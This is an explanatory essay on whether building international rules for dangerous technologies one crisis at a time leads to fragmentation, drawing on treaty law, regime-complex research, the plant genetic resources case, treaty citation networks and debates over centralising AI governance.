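# Piecemeal and Comprehensive Design of International Arrangements for Dangerous Technologies

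## What is the difference between piecemeal and comprehensive design?

An international arrangement is any set of rules, bodies or commitments that several states share. States have made arrangements for many technologies that can do harm across borders, including nuclear power, toxic chemicals, aircraft, oil tankers and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some arrangements came from piecemeal assembly, in which states add one part at a time, usually after an accident or a scandal, with no plan for the whole. Others came from comprehensive design, in which states negotiate one arrangement meant to cover the whole problem and all the states that matter.

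A common complaint against piecemeal assembly is that it leads to fragmentation, the division of rules and members among separate arrangements. The United Nations report *Gaps in international environmental law and environment-related instruments* (2018) makes this complaint about environmental law. States had adopted more than 500 environmental agreements, each legally separate from the rest, and the report attributes the resulting disorder to "incremental and piecemeal" law-making. Whether the complaint also holds for dangerous technologies depends largely on what "piecemeal" and "fragmented" mean, since each word covers several things that need not occur together.

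### What states agree to, and how

International arrangements are usually built from treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so conventions, pacts, charters and protocols can all be treaties. A bilateral treaty has two parties and a multilateral treaty has more, sometimes nearly every state. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas) also describes plurilateral treaties, which outsiders can join only if the existing parties agree. A plurilateral treaty is one legal form of a club, a small group of states that sets rules first and admits others on its own terms.

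States also write down commitments that they do not intend as law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, is still working on a definition of these. In May 2026 its drafting committee provisionally defined them as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law, as the committee's chair explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). The committee deliberately included "as such" because a non-binding text may later help lawyers to interpret a treaty, and it may have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

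Signing a multilateral treaty usually does not make a state a party to it, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). A signature obliges the state only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The government then seeks approval at home, passes whatever laws it needs, and deposits an instrument of ratification, the document by which it consents to the treaty's obligations. Ratification generally has no deadline, so a state can sign and stay outside the treaty indefinitely, and a list of signatories can overstate the treaty's membership. A state that never signed can usually join later through accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty binds none of these states until it enters into force.

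Some treaties create standing bodies, typically a conference of the parties that meets to make decisions and a secretariat that handles administration. Many of these conferences decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no state formally objects. This rule reassures reluctant states but also gives each of them a veto.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and a procedure for adding detailed agreements, called protocols, later. Villalobos and Maas list its usual parts: objectives for everything that follows, broad commitments that are binding even if vague, and a conference and secretariat to organise the later negotiations. Usually, only parties to the convention may join its protocols. Some conventions require more at the start. A state that joins the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, for example, must accept at least two of its protocols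 at the same time. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, saw benefits in the method but cautioned that conventions and protocols are still treaties, and that the form itself does not make them easier to negotiate or more flexible.

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of institutions that overlap on one subject, with none ranking above the others. Raustiala and Victor developed the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* by studying the rules on who owns seeds and plant genes. States had spread these rules over at least five sets of agreements with different forums and participants, and no agreed hierarchy determined which should prevail if two clashed. The term is descriptive and doesn't imply that such an arrangement is good or bad. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place regime complexes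 in the middle of a range from fully integrated institutions to scattered ones with weak links or none.

### Four choices inside one word

Lawyers use "piecemeal" more narrowly than diplomats and journalists do. Villalobos and Maas, following Matz-Lück, call an approach piecemeal when states regulate one isolated aspect of a larger problem, as it stands at the time, and set up no mechanism for later agreements. This definition does not involve accidents or the number of members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore counts as piecemeal, although nearly every state has joined it. Villalobos and Maas regard weapons treaties of this type as more specific, and generally more robust, than framework conventions.

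The ordinary distinction between piecemeal and comprehensive design combines four separate choices. States choose whether to act before or after an incident, whether to cover one hazard or many, and whether to include a few states or all of them. They also choose whether to have a plan for the whole, meaning an agreed idea of which parts are still to come and a procedure for adding them.

Real arrangements are often piecemeal on some of the four dimensions and comprehensive on others. In the usual picture of piecemeal design, a few states react to an accident, regulate only the hazard that caused it, and create no lasting institution. States wrote the Basel Convention of 1989 after scandals over the dumping of toxic waste and confined it mainly to shipments across borders, but they opened it to all countries and left liability to a later protocol. States have also made many ship safety rules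 after accidents, but within one standing body.

How to fix fragmentation depends on its cause. If the cause is the lack of a plan, waiting for an incident does little damage as long as a plan is ready when one occurs. If the cause is small membership, a plan will not help much until more states join.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

"Fragmented" can also mean several things. Two arrangements may affect each other but have no procedure for sharing information or coordinating their decisions. There may be a state, place or hazard that no arrangement covers. Or the rules may conflict, so that a state cannot obey one without breaking another.

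The UN's survey of environmental law uses "gap" for nearly all of these problems, including defects within an agreement, overlaps and conflicts between agreements, and the absence of any rule. A term this broad makes gaps easy to find but hard to fix, because different kinds need different remedies. Two secretariats can often fix a missing link by agreeing to share reports. A gap in coverage requires new members or new rules, and a conflict requires someone to give up or reinterpret a rule they wanted.

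An arrangement can have one of these problems without the others. The United Nations found that rules on preventing and responding to industrial accidents are largely regional and cover Europe and North America. States developed them in response to disasters such as the chemical releases at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 and Bhopal, India, in 1984, yet India lies outside the region. This gap in coverage would remain even if the regional rules were consistent with each other.

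The reverse happened with plant genes. The biodiversity convention and the World Trade Organization have broadly the same members, yet Raustiala and Victor found that their rules on intellectual property and the sharing of benefits diverged. Environment ministries dominated the convention, while trade and finance ministries dominated the WTO, so the same governments pursued different aims in each. Wider membership could not have fixed this. The inconsistencies persisted at what Raustiala and Victor call the "joints" between agreements, and seldom within a single agreement.

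### Ten states and three pacts

Suppose ten states worry about a dangerous device. After a series of incidents, they conclude three separate pacts on accident reporting, export controls and testing.

| States | Accident-reporting pact | Export pact | Testing pact | Pacts joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
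| 8 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | no | no | no | 0 |

Full coverage would mean 30 memberships (ten states times three pacts), and there are 17. Eight of the ten states have joined the accident-reporting pact, but only states 3 and 4 have joined all three pacts, and states 9 and 10 have joined none. How much these gaps matter depends on which states can supply the device. If only states 3 and 4 can build or export it, the export pact already covers every supplier. If state 9 can build it too, buyers can get it from there instead.

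Suppose state 8 reports a faulty valve to the secretariat of the accident-reporting pact. The laboratory that runs tests under the testing pact could look for the same fault in other models, but neither pact has a procedure for forwarding the report. Five states belong to both pacts, and an official in one of them may or may not pass the report on. If all ten states joined all three pacts, coverage would be complete, but there would still be no procedure for forwarding reports to the laboratory.

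Conflicting definitions add a further problem. Suppose the export pact forbids its members to send military devices to non-members, and classes a device as military if its maker built it for an army. The testing pact requires its members to send a sample of every civilian device to the joint laboratory in state 6, and classes any device below a certain power as civilian. A low-power device built for an army is then military under the export pact and civilian under the testing pact. The testing pact therefore requires states 3 and 4 to send a sample to state 6, while the export pact forbids it.

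The contradiction affects the two states that have joined every arrangement, but not states 9 and 10. Adding members may make things worse or better. If state 5 joined the export pact, a gap would shrink, but a third state would face the contradiction. If state 6 joined, the contradiction would disappear, because shipments to the laboratory would no longer leave the pact.

Real AI initiatives have a similar pattern of membership. A United Nations advisory body counted participation in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024).

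Seven countries took part in all seven and 118 in none, and 44 of the remaining 68 took part in only one or two. The count leaves out texts that states adopted within the UN. It includes endorsements of declarations and a seat in one drafting group, so it measures participation more than legal duty. The UN has since held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, published by Brookings, describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. Taking part in the dialogue did not bind any state, so it did not extend the coverage of actual rules. Definitions are also a weak point. The United Nations advisory body noted that the organisations writing AI standards have no agreed meaning for "safety", "fairness" or "transparency", which can lead to a contradiction like that of states 3 and 4.

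### The claim under test

The claim is that when states govern a dangerous technology piecemeal, they end up with more missing links, gaps in coverage or conflicting rules than they would have under the best comprehensive design they could have agreed on at the time. It also holds that this fragmentation makes them worse at preventing or containing harm. Piecemeal design could lead to more fragmentation without having that second effect.

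Testing whether piecemeal design leads to fragmentation requires evidence about the links between agreements, their coverage and their consistency. Counting treaties cannot test this, because piecemeal design produces more than one agreement by definition.

It would count against the half about fragmentation if states had built an arrangement in pieces, without a plan, and it had still acquired working links, nearly full membership and consistent definitions, or if a comprehensive design had fragmented. Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention would make fragmentation less likely, but they acknowledge that states might ratify different protocols with different reservations, which would produce a membership table much like the one above. Evidence against the half about harm would include divided arrangements that did as well as unified ones against similar hazards, or gaps that did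 no damage because every state with the technology had already joined.

Much depends on what the states "could have agreed at the time". Suppose the ten states had negotiated a single treaty with the same three sets of duties, to be accepted whole or not at all. If each state's willingness stayed the same, only states 3 and 4 would join, and the number of memberships would fall from 17 to six. A defender of comprehensive design could reasonably reply that a single negotiation allows trades. State 8, for example, might accept export controls in return for access to test results. Whether such trades were available is a factual question in each case, and often a disputed one.

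Keohane and Victor expect comprehensive institutions where nearly all the most powerful actors have similar interests. Diverging interests may lead states both to negotiate piecemeal and to end up with fragmented rules, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that piecemeal negotiation causes the fragmentation. Cases in which equally divided states tried different methods, or in which the same states changed method partway, provide better evidence.

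## Does building one crisis at a time lead to fragmentation?

Disagreement among states can lead to both piecemeal assembly and fragmentation, so the claim that one causes the other needs a mechanism. The usual argument is that an incident draws attention to one hazard, and governments define the problem as that hazard and take it to the nearest forum willing to deal with it. The forum's members agree on definitions and procedures, which then become hard to change. Years later, a different incident looks like a different problem, other officials handle it, and it ends up in another forum. After several rounds, the same governments have several unconnected sets of rules, each covering a different group of members.

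The ten states could have ended up with their three pacts by responding to one crisis at a time. Suppose a device catches fire on a ship, and transport ministries from eight states write the accident-reporting pact. Smugglers later sell a device to an armed group, and customs officials from four states write the export pact. Then a batch of devices fails in use, and engineers from five states write the testing pact. Customs officials care who a device was made for, while engineers care how powerful it is, so they draw the line between military and civilian devices in different places. The contradiction is unintended, and no one was responsible for checking for it.

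Global health developed partly along these lines. *Global Health: a centralized network searching (in vain) for hierarchy* (Moon, 2021) describes how a thin set of formal rules among states grew into a dense but fragmented network of hundreds of governments and other organisations. Moon attributes key features of the network to particular emergencies, including HIV/AIDS, the West African Ebola epidemic and Covid-19, but also gives weight to broader global trends. Crises can evidently shape the parts of an arrangement, but the history of rules on plant genes suggests that an arrangement can fragment without them.

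### How plant genes came under five sets of rules

States wrote rules about who owns seeds without a disaster prompting them. For most of history, anyone could take a sample of a plant and breed from it. Raustiala and Victor attribute the change to technology and money. Commercial seed companies had emerged by the 1920s and wanted protection against copying. Genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered bacteria. Plants came to seem so valuable that firms wanted to own the varieties they had improved, and countries rich in wild plants wanted to own the wild ones. Governments ended up with rules spread across five international arrangements.

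| Set of agreements | Main participants | Position on ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convention on new plant varieties (UPOV), 1961 | Plant breeders | Breeders have rights over the varieties they develop |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), from 1983 | Agriculture ministries | Plant genes are the common heritage of mankind; reversed in 1991 |
| International crop gene banks (CGIAR) | Crop research centres | Samples are open to everyone |
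| Biodiversity convention, 1992 | Environment ministries | States control the genes on their territory and should share in the profits |
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), 1994 | Trade negotiators and patent lawyers | Members must protect new plant varieties, by patents or a special system |

As in crisis-driven rule-making, governments in this case dealt with one aspect at a time and had no plan for the rest. That may matter more than whether an accident started the process.

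States also often go forum shopping, which means choosing the institution most likely to give them the result they want rather than the nearest willing one. Developing countries took the seed question to the FAO, which was open to all states and where they had the most influence. The United States preferred the trade talks that created the WTO, because countries that wanted access to its market had to accept patent rules as part of the package. Developing countries used the biodiversity talks, which were easier to join and to add new demands to, to seek what they could not get in the trade talks.

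Some of the resulting contradictions were deliberate. Raustiala and Victor use the term "strategic inconsistency" for cases where states write a rule that conflicts with one elsewhere to force others to renegotiate. Developing countries did this in 1983, when they had the FAO declare that commercially bred plant varieties, as well as wild plants, were common heritage. A comprehensive design would not have removed the motive for such moves, but it might have left fewer forums in which to make them.

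The argument that crises lead to fragmentation requires early rules to become fixed, and here they did to a considerable extent. By the time the trade negotiators turned to plants in the late 1980s, breeders had established one set of rights in the 1961 convention and their opponents had put the contrary principle into the FAO text. Theories of cooperation often assume that negotiators have no such earlier rules to deal with. The negotiators could not agree on a single rule. They required either patents or an "effective *sui generis* system", meaning one specially designed for plants, and promised to review the matter after four years. By the end of 2003 that review had barely begun.

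Raustiala and Victor contrast this with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its negotiators also had diverging interests, but they had no earlier rules on those chemicals to work around, and they could write precise limits with clear timetables. They only had to word the trade sanctions carefully to avoid a clash with trade law. A comprehensive treaty appears to be easier to write before the partial ones exist than afterwards. This is one form of lock-in, the growing difficulty of changing rules once technology, industry and institutions have adapted to them.

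Even so, the FAO reversed its position within eight years. In 1983 its members declared all plant genes common heritage, in 1989 they reinterpreted the phrase to win over reluctant industrial countries, and in 1991 they recognised each state's sovereignty over its own plants. Developing countries had come to think they would gain more from ownership than from open access. Earlier rules constrained the wording of some later ones but did not stop the system as a whole from moving from common heritage to property.

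The FAO could change course quickly because it had a narrow agenda. It adopted the principle of sovereignty while diplomats were still circulating the same language in drafts of the biodiversity convention. Raustiala and Victor found that specialised forums tended to wait for a consensus and then write it down. Broad negotiations with a public deadline were less able to wait. The biodiversity convention had to be ready for the 1992 Rio summit, and the rules on plant patents were one item in a huge trade package that nobody wanted to hold up. Both ended in agreement, partly because the negotiators left the wording vague, and these agreements tended to clash with others. The broader negotiations therefore caused much of the inconsistency, which critics usually blame on piecemeal rule-making.

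The crop gene banks had always given samples to anyone, but the biodiversity convention gave states control over access. The banks tried to separate samples collected before 1992 from later ones, but a modern crop variety can descend from dozens of strains, and tracing each improvement to a country was nearly impossible. States eventually wrote another treaty, which put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a shared pool and required some commercial users to pay into a common fund. According to *What Kind of Goods Are Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture?*, they adopted it in 2001 and it took effect in 2004, roughly a decade after the conflict arose.

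One case can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter (2022) warn that studies of regime complexes in a single field are liable to selection bias, and Raustiala and Victor themselves consider the plant case unusually intricate. Scholars looking for overlapping institutions are likely to pick a subject where the overlaps cause trouble, so arrangements whose parts fit together smoothly get less attention.

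### How separate agreements become connected

Negotiators generally know about earlier treaties and refer to them in new ones, for several reasons given in Kim's *The emergent network structure of the multilateral environmental agreement system* (2013). Often they are just acknowledging earlier work, as when the drafters of the 1992 climate convention recalled the ozone treaties in its preamble. They also borrow definitions. For example, regional agreements on the sea take the meaning of terms such as "dumping" from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which prevents the kind of contradiction that states 3 and 4 face over military devices. They may also settle in advance which treaty prevails, as the parties to the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992 did when they gave priority to the obligations in certain named environmental treaties.

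Kim also cites international lawyers who think a treaty's rules can apply to states that never ratified it, if those states ratify a later treaty that cites it. In that case, a cross-reference would narrow a gap in coverage as well as connect the two treaties.

Treaty clauses written to avoid conflict with other agreements do not always work. When states negotiated a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms under the biodiversity convention, they spent a great deal of effort on a savings clause meant to protect WTO rules from any inconsistency with the new ones. Raustiala and Victor note that lawyers still disagree about whether such clauses establish which rule takes precedence.

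International organisations can also coordinate without anyone rewriting a treaty. One organisation can defer to another, accepting its authority over a question, for instance by adopting its rules. For *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), Pratt collected more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations working on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to concentrate their own rule-making on separate parts of the subject. This division of labour makes two bodies less likely to write conflicting rules on the same point. The evidence is a correlation, so the division of labour might also come first and make deference easier.

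Efficiency was only part of the explanation. Organisations with weaker member states also tended to defer to those with more powerful members. The rules may then become consistent because weaker states have given way rather than because the rules suit everyone. This deference depends on a clear difference in power, so two rival organisations with equally strong members have less reason to give way to each other.

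If deference continues long enough, it may produce a ranking of institutions that no treaty created. Alter and Raustiala (2018) treat the lack of an agreed hierarchy, more than the number of institutions, as the central difficulty of regime complexes. Elsig, Kim and colleagues (a different Kim) argue that some complexes are more hierarchical than others, and that they tend to become more hierarchical as institutions multiply and the links between them intensify. The final step of the argument from crises to fragmentation is therefore doubtful. Even if a later incident goes to a new forum, the officials there can adopt an older forum's definitions.

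### Counting the citations between treaties

Kim tested how connected environmental treaties had become, using a list of 747 treaties concluded between 1857 and 2012, each among three or more governments. Most of the list came from two databases. Kim searched the texts for references to other treaties on the list and found 1,001. Automating the search was not feasible because drafters did not use the treaties' formal titles consistently.

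The main measure is the share of all treaties that belong to the largest connected group. Two treaties are in the same group if a chain of references joins them, regardless of which treaty cites which. Suppose there are ten treaties, A to J. B and C both cite A, E cites D, and the other five have no links. The largest group is A, B and C, or 30% of the treaties. If states then write five more treaties that cite nothing, the largest group still has three members, but its share falls to 20% (three of 15). If they next write one treaty that cites both C and E, it joins the two groups, and the largest group now has six of the 16 treaties, or 37.5%. That one treaty nearly doubles the measure, although the officials who run B and E may never have spoken to each other.

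The real numbers moved in a similar way. Governments wrote many unconnected treaties in the decades after 1945, and by 1975 there were 252 treaties in 128 separate groups. The largest group contained 14 of them, or 5.6%. That group's share rose from 1976, and by 2012 it contained 421 of the 747 treaties, or 56%. Another 152 treaties (20%) still had no link to any other, and the remaining 174 (23%) were in small groups.

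Much of the change came around 1992, when a few new treaties connected parts of the network that had been far apart. The average number of steps between two connected treaties fell from 6.53 to 5.47 in a single year, and was 4.70 by 2012.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that treaties written separately must stay separate. Kim describes the process as self-organisation, since no one designed the network, and concludes that scholars should not assume that the whole is fragmented. But the process was also partly planned. Kim's turning points follow the UN's Stockholm conference of 1972 and coincide with the Rio summit of 1992, both large planned events rather than responses to a particular accident. After Stockholm, the new UN Environment Programme sponsored a series of agreements on regional seas. Protocols often contain a provision defining their relationship to their parent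 convention, so framework conventions produce links by design. States also negotiated the most cited treaty, the Convention on the Law of the Sea (66 citations), as a comprehensive treaty, and many of the separate agreements connect to each other through it.

The citations are also very unevenly spread. The most-cited tenth of treaties receive about 65% of them, and at least half of all treaties have never been cited.

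A random network provides a crude baseline for the 56% figure. Kim's network has 986 distinct links, an average of about 2.64 per treaty. In a random network with as many treaties and links, the share *S* of treaties in the largest group would approximately satisfy *S* = 1 − e^(−2.64*S*), which gives about 91%. Only about 7% of treaties would have no links, compared with the actual 20%. Real treaties are therefore much less connected than the number of references alone would suggest, mainly because those references cluster. Some of this separation is harmless, since an agreement on one river has little reason to cite an agreement on whales.

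The references cluster by subject. Within the largest group, Kim identified 20 clusters, with many references inside each and few between them. Three of them cover nuclear matters, hazardous waste, and maritime safety and liability, and a ship carrying radioactive waste could raise questions in all three. Kim points out that removing the few links between clusters could break up the network, while removing the same number inside clusters would do much less damage. The total number of references may therefore be a poor measure of how well the rules connect for an incident that crosses subjects.

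### What citations leave out

Kim calls the citation network "symbolic" because its links record what negotiators considered relevant when they wrote the text. A link doesn't show that institutions cooperate in practice. The phrase "recalling the convention on hazardous waste" in a preamble creates one whether or not the two secretariats ever exchange a report. The citations also don't show who has joined each agreement, and Kim suggests adding membership data. The measure detects missing links between texts, but it is little help in finding gaps in coverage or conflicting rules.

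The way the measure is built also favours integration. Kim's method never removes a treaty or a link, so a connected group cannot split, even if its members stop working together. The share can still fall, as it did until 1975, but only when new, unconnected treaties are added, so the measure cannot detect an arrangement that breaks up later. Part of the increase in the share may also show only that diplomats began to write longer preambles. Treaties from before the mid-1940s often contain no references, and the average number per treaty grew rapidly after 1992.

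Kim also errs in the other direction by leaving out amendments and the decisions that treaty bodies adopt after a treaty is in force. These had become a major way of developing environmental law by the 2000s, when states were concluding few new treaties. Some treaties that look isolated may have become connected in practice through such decisions.

For dangerous technologies, the larger difficulty is that most of these treaties deal with other subjects, such as fisheries, wildlife and rivers, so the totals cannot show whether nuclear or chemical agreements became connected at the same pace. *Governance fragmentation*, a review of the literature, finds that the wider research also focuses strongly on planetary systems such as the climate and the oceans. Pace matters because even the encouraging result took decades. Kim and Mackey (2013), in *International Environmental Law as a Complex Adaptive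 System*, accept that treaties organise themselves and adapt, but question whether they do so fast enough and in the right direction to protect the environment.

### Networks of countries and organisations

A later study, *What does network analysis teach us about international environmental cooperation?* (Carattini, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2023), addressed membership with a different kind of network. It linked countries that had signed the same environmental treaties, using 546 treaties from 1948 to 2015. Treaties with fewer signatories counted for more, on the theory that states cooperate more closely in small groups. The study kept a link only if two countries had co-signed significantly more treaties than chance would predict.

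A significant network began to appear in 1971 and was stable by 1980. After that it grew denser, and countries that belonged to more treaties tended to ratify new ones faster. The results held when Carattini and colleagues stopped counting dormant treaties, which partly addresses the concern that links never disappear. They also held without UN-sponsored treaties, so the growth did not depend on one central organisation. However, two countries can sign 20 treaties together while the bodies that run those treaties ignore each other. The study is evidence that piecemeal treaty-making can bring in nearly every country, but it is weaker evidence on whether the rules fit together.

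It also compared six subjects. Cooperation was most intense on waste and hazardous substances, the group closest to dangerous technologies. It was weaker and less cohesive on air and atmosphere, where UN treaties had the most influence on the network. This is better evidence that arrangements differ by subject than that many small treaties work better than a few large ones. The weighting makes lower measured cooperation likely where there are a few large treaties, since a treaty with nearly universal membership adds very little to the link between any two of its members.

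Research on organisations is less encouraging. Bogers, Biermann and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the Sustainable Development Goals on a network of 276 international organizations*, found that fragmentation increased after the goals took effect. In 2015 the UN had adopted this common set of 17 goals, covering matters from poverty to the oceans, partly to get organisations in different fields to work together. The study used 1.5 million hyperlinks between the organisations' websites to measure their connections, over a period that the GlobalGoals Project's *The SDGs are strengthening organizational silos* gives as 2012 to 2019. Organisations became more likely to link to others working on the same goal, and the separation was stronger outside the UN system and among regional organisations.

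Kim also worked on this study, and the two results are compatible. Treaty texts can cite each other more while organisations divide into groups, because drafting a reference takes much less effort than working together. Hyperlinks are only a rough sign of cooperation, and the timing doesn't prove that the goals caused the increase. *Fragmentation and coordination in sustainability governance* (van Driel, Biermann and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers still know little about how much fragmentation affects coordination between organisations.

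The one exception was the UN system, where *SDGs have strengthened silos in network of international organisations* (Utrecht University, 2022) reports that divisions between subjects decreased. The goals may have had their intended effect there. UN agencies had stronger reasons to follow a UN plan than regional organisations did. A comprehensive plan may help mainly where organisations already answer to the states or bodies that adopted it.

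## Is a fragmented arrangement worse than a unified one?

Piecemeal assembly sometimes leaves rules divided, but this is not always harmful. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares fragmented and centralised arrangements using the history of trade, environmental and other regimes. It defines an arrangement as centralised if a single umbrella body has authority over the subject, and treats centralisation as a matter of degree. A centralised arrangement need not come from comprehensive design, since states can also build a central body gradually from parts.

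### Six considerations from other fields

The first of their six considerations, political power, favours centralisation. A strong central body can influence states and rival organisations in ways that scattered bodies cannot. Their main example is the World Trade Organization. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. To show what can happen without a central body, Cihon and colleagues point to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Under the Montreal Protocol, industry adopted these gases in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but HFCs are potent greenhouse gases. No body had authority over both the ozone and climate treaties to resolve the conflict, and states agreed to phase HFCs down only in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

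Both examples are more mixed than they look. The WTO's influence reduced conflict between trade and environmental rules by discouraging environmental negotiators from using a tool they might have needed. The separate ozone treaty also helped the climate. Keohane and Victor cite research that found it had a much bigger effect on warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission limits for industrial countries.

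Centralisation also has advantages in efficiency and participation. Hundreds of environmental agreements have produced what lawyers call "treaty congestion", in which governments pay for travel to many forums, report to many bodies and fund secretariats that duplicate each other's work. Poorer states and civil society groups find this hardest to afford. Powerful states and large companies can send someone to every meeting, so many forums may increase their influence even when none formally favours them.

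Centralised arrangements can be slow to negotiate, which counts against them. Negotiators took three years to write the Kyoto Protocol, and it took another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The larger number of parties was not the only reason for the difference, because the later round also covered harder subjects, such as patent rules for plants. But that round also created the WTO, so the long negotiation was part of what it took to set up the central body that Cihon and colleagues admire.

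Another worry is that central bodies are brittle. Lobbyists can concentrate on a single institution, and critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Old procedures can be hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its own in the 1990s. If a central body fails, everything it handles fails with it, whereas a decentralised arrangement fails completely only if all its parts fail at once.

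That last argument depends on whether the institutions back each other up or divide the work. Suppose each of the three pacts among the ten states has a 10% chance of failing in a given decade, independently of the others. If any one pact could do the whole job, the chance of losing all protection would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But each pact controls a different hazard, so the chance that at least one hazard goes uncontrolled is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 27%. A single body with the same 10% risk would fail less often but would lose all three functions when it did. Dividing the work among institutions makes conflicting rules less likely, but it also removes the backup that makes many institutions safer than one.

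Another argument against centralisation is that strict rules tend to discourage states from joining, a trade-off that political scientists have also modelled formally. Cihon and colleagues say that negotiators gave the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change few legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States then withdrew anyway. Separate agreements might bring in states that would refuse a full package. Cihon and colleagues cite the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a US-led climate club that some scholars credit with securing voluntary commitments from countries without Kyoto targets. Keohane and Victor, however, report that few people found the club's benefits credible, partly because some of the US administration that created it opposed any action on warming. Bringing a reluctant state into a smaller agreement is of little use if the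 state then does nothing.

Forum shopping can do harm or good. Developed countries moved intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But when slow weapons talks were not producing a ban on anti-personnel mines, frustrated campaigners and some states took the issue to a new forum. It produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the mines, though the most powerful military states did not join.

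Cihon and colleagues are also undecided about coordination. A central body can prevent conflicting mandates, but separate bodies can sometimes coordinate on their own. The postwar trade agreement and many regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades and involved much inaction and forum shopping.

Two considerations therefore favour centralisation, two count against it, and two depend on design. The quality of the examples matters more than the count, and trade provides an example for four of the six. The WTO had the backing of the United States, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have formalised American power. If so, a central body without American support would not have the WTO's influence. A state that blocks progress in several small forums could also block it in one large forum.

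Cihon and colleagues mainly warn that states could lock in a bad central body, an outcome they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". A body that collapses publicly could discredit better proposals, but one that survives and achieves little could block them for longer, because governments can cite it as proof that they have already acted. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation, expansion in modules, and sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless states renew them. Separate agreements can become just as hard to change, so these precautions would help with them too.

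In 2020, Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation in AI governance to continue, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* has since urged governments to accept it. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps before harm occurs. These questions closely match the problems of conflicting rules, missing links and gaps in coverage. The later journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, keeps the same advice.

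### Better than any unified arrangement states would accept

Keohane and Victor make a stronger case for loose arrangements, but only in comparison with unified ones that states might accept. They start from the variety of problems within climate change. Governments have to coordinate limits on emissions, compensate reluctant countries, adapt to warming and encourage new technology. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet poses almost the opposite difficulty from cutting emissions, because one state might do it too readily. Keohane and Victor doubt that a single institution could handle all these problems when powerful states also want different things.

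Critics describe a unified arrangement as an institutional monopoly whose mistakes are hard to fix. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let industrial countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing countries, but perhaps two-thirds of the credits did not represent genuine cuts. Reform was difficult because many governments could veto changes and some wanted more credits rather than better ones. Kazakhstan spent over a decade asking to join the group of countries with emission limits so that it could trade in carbon markets, but Kyoto's procedures kept it out. The parent climate convention went for years without formal voting rules because adopting them required unanimity and oil-exporting countries refused.

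A regime complex offers ways around such vetoes. It is flexible across issues, because different groups of states can adopt different rules for different problems, and adaptable over time, because states can change one part without reopening the rest. Governments unhappy with Kyoto's credits, for instance, could set stricter standards among themselves and trade with any country that matched them. Buyers could then compare several kinds of credit, and later negotiators would have evidence about which rules worked.

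A fragmented arrangement does not always have these advantages. A badly connected set of institutions may have more veto points than a single treaty, and governments may choose whichever institution has the weakest rules. In their 2010 draft, Keohane and Victor proposed six criteria for judging a regime complex and rated the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 poorly on all of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Weakness in the Kyoto period |
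| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce each other | Some economic competitors had binding limits and others had none |
| Accountability | Others can hold states and officials to standards and impose sanctions | Many states had no binding limits against which to judge them |
| Effectiveness | Appropriate rules and reasonable compliance | No credible means of securing compliance |
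| Determinacy | Rules clear enough for people to plan around | No compulsory procedure for settling disputes |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would overturn the arrangement | The United States was dissatisfied and might undermine it |
| Epistemic quality | Rules fit scientific knowledge, managers are accountable, and states can revise the rules | The rules had little effect on world emissions and were hard to change |

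These criteria can conflict. A regime complex can adapt when scientists learn something new, partly because it gives up some of the certainty that long-term investments such as power stations need. Countries also learn from a variety of approaches only if someone compares the results. After the Paris Agreement, Sabel and Victor called for institutions to review countries' pledges and assess which policies worked. They warned that without such institutions, the agreement might have little real effect.

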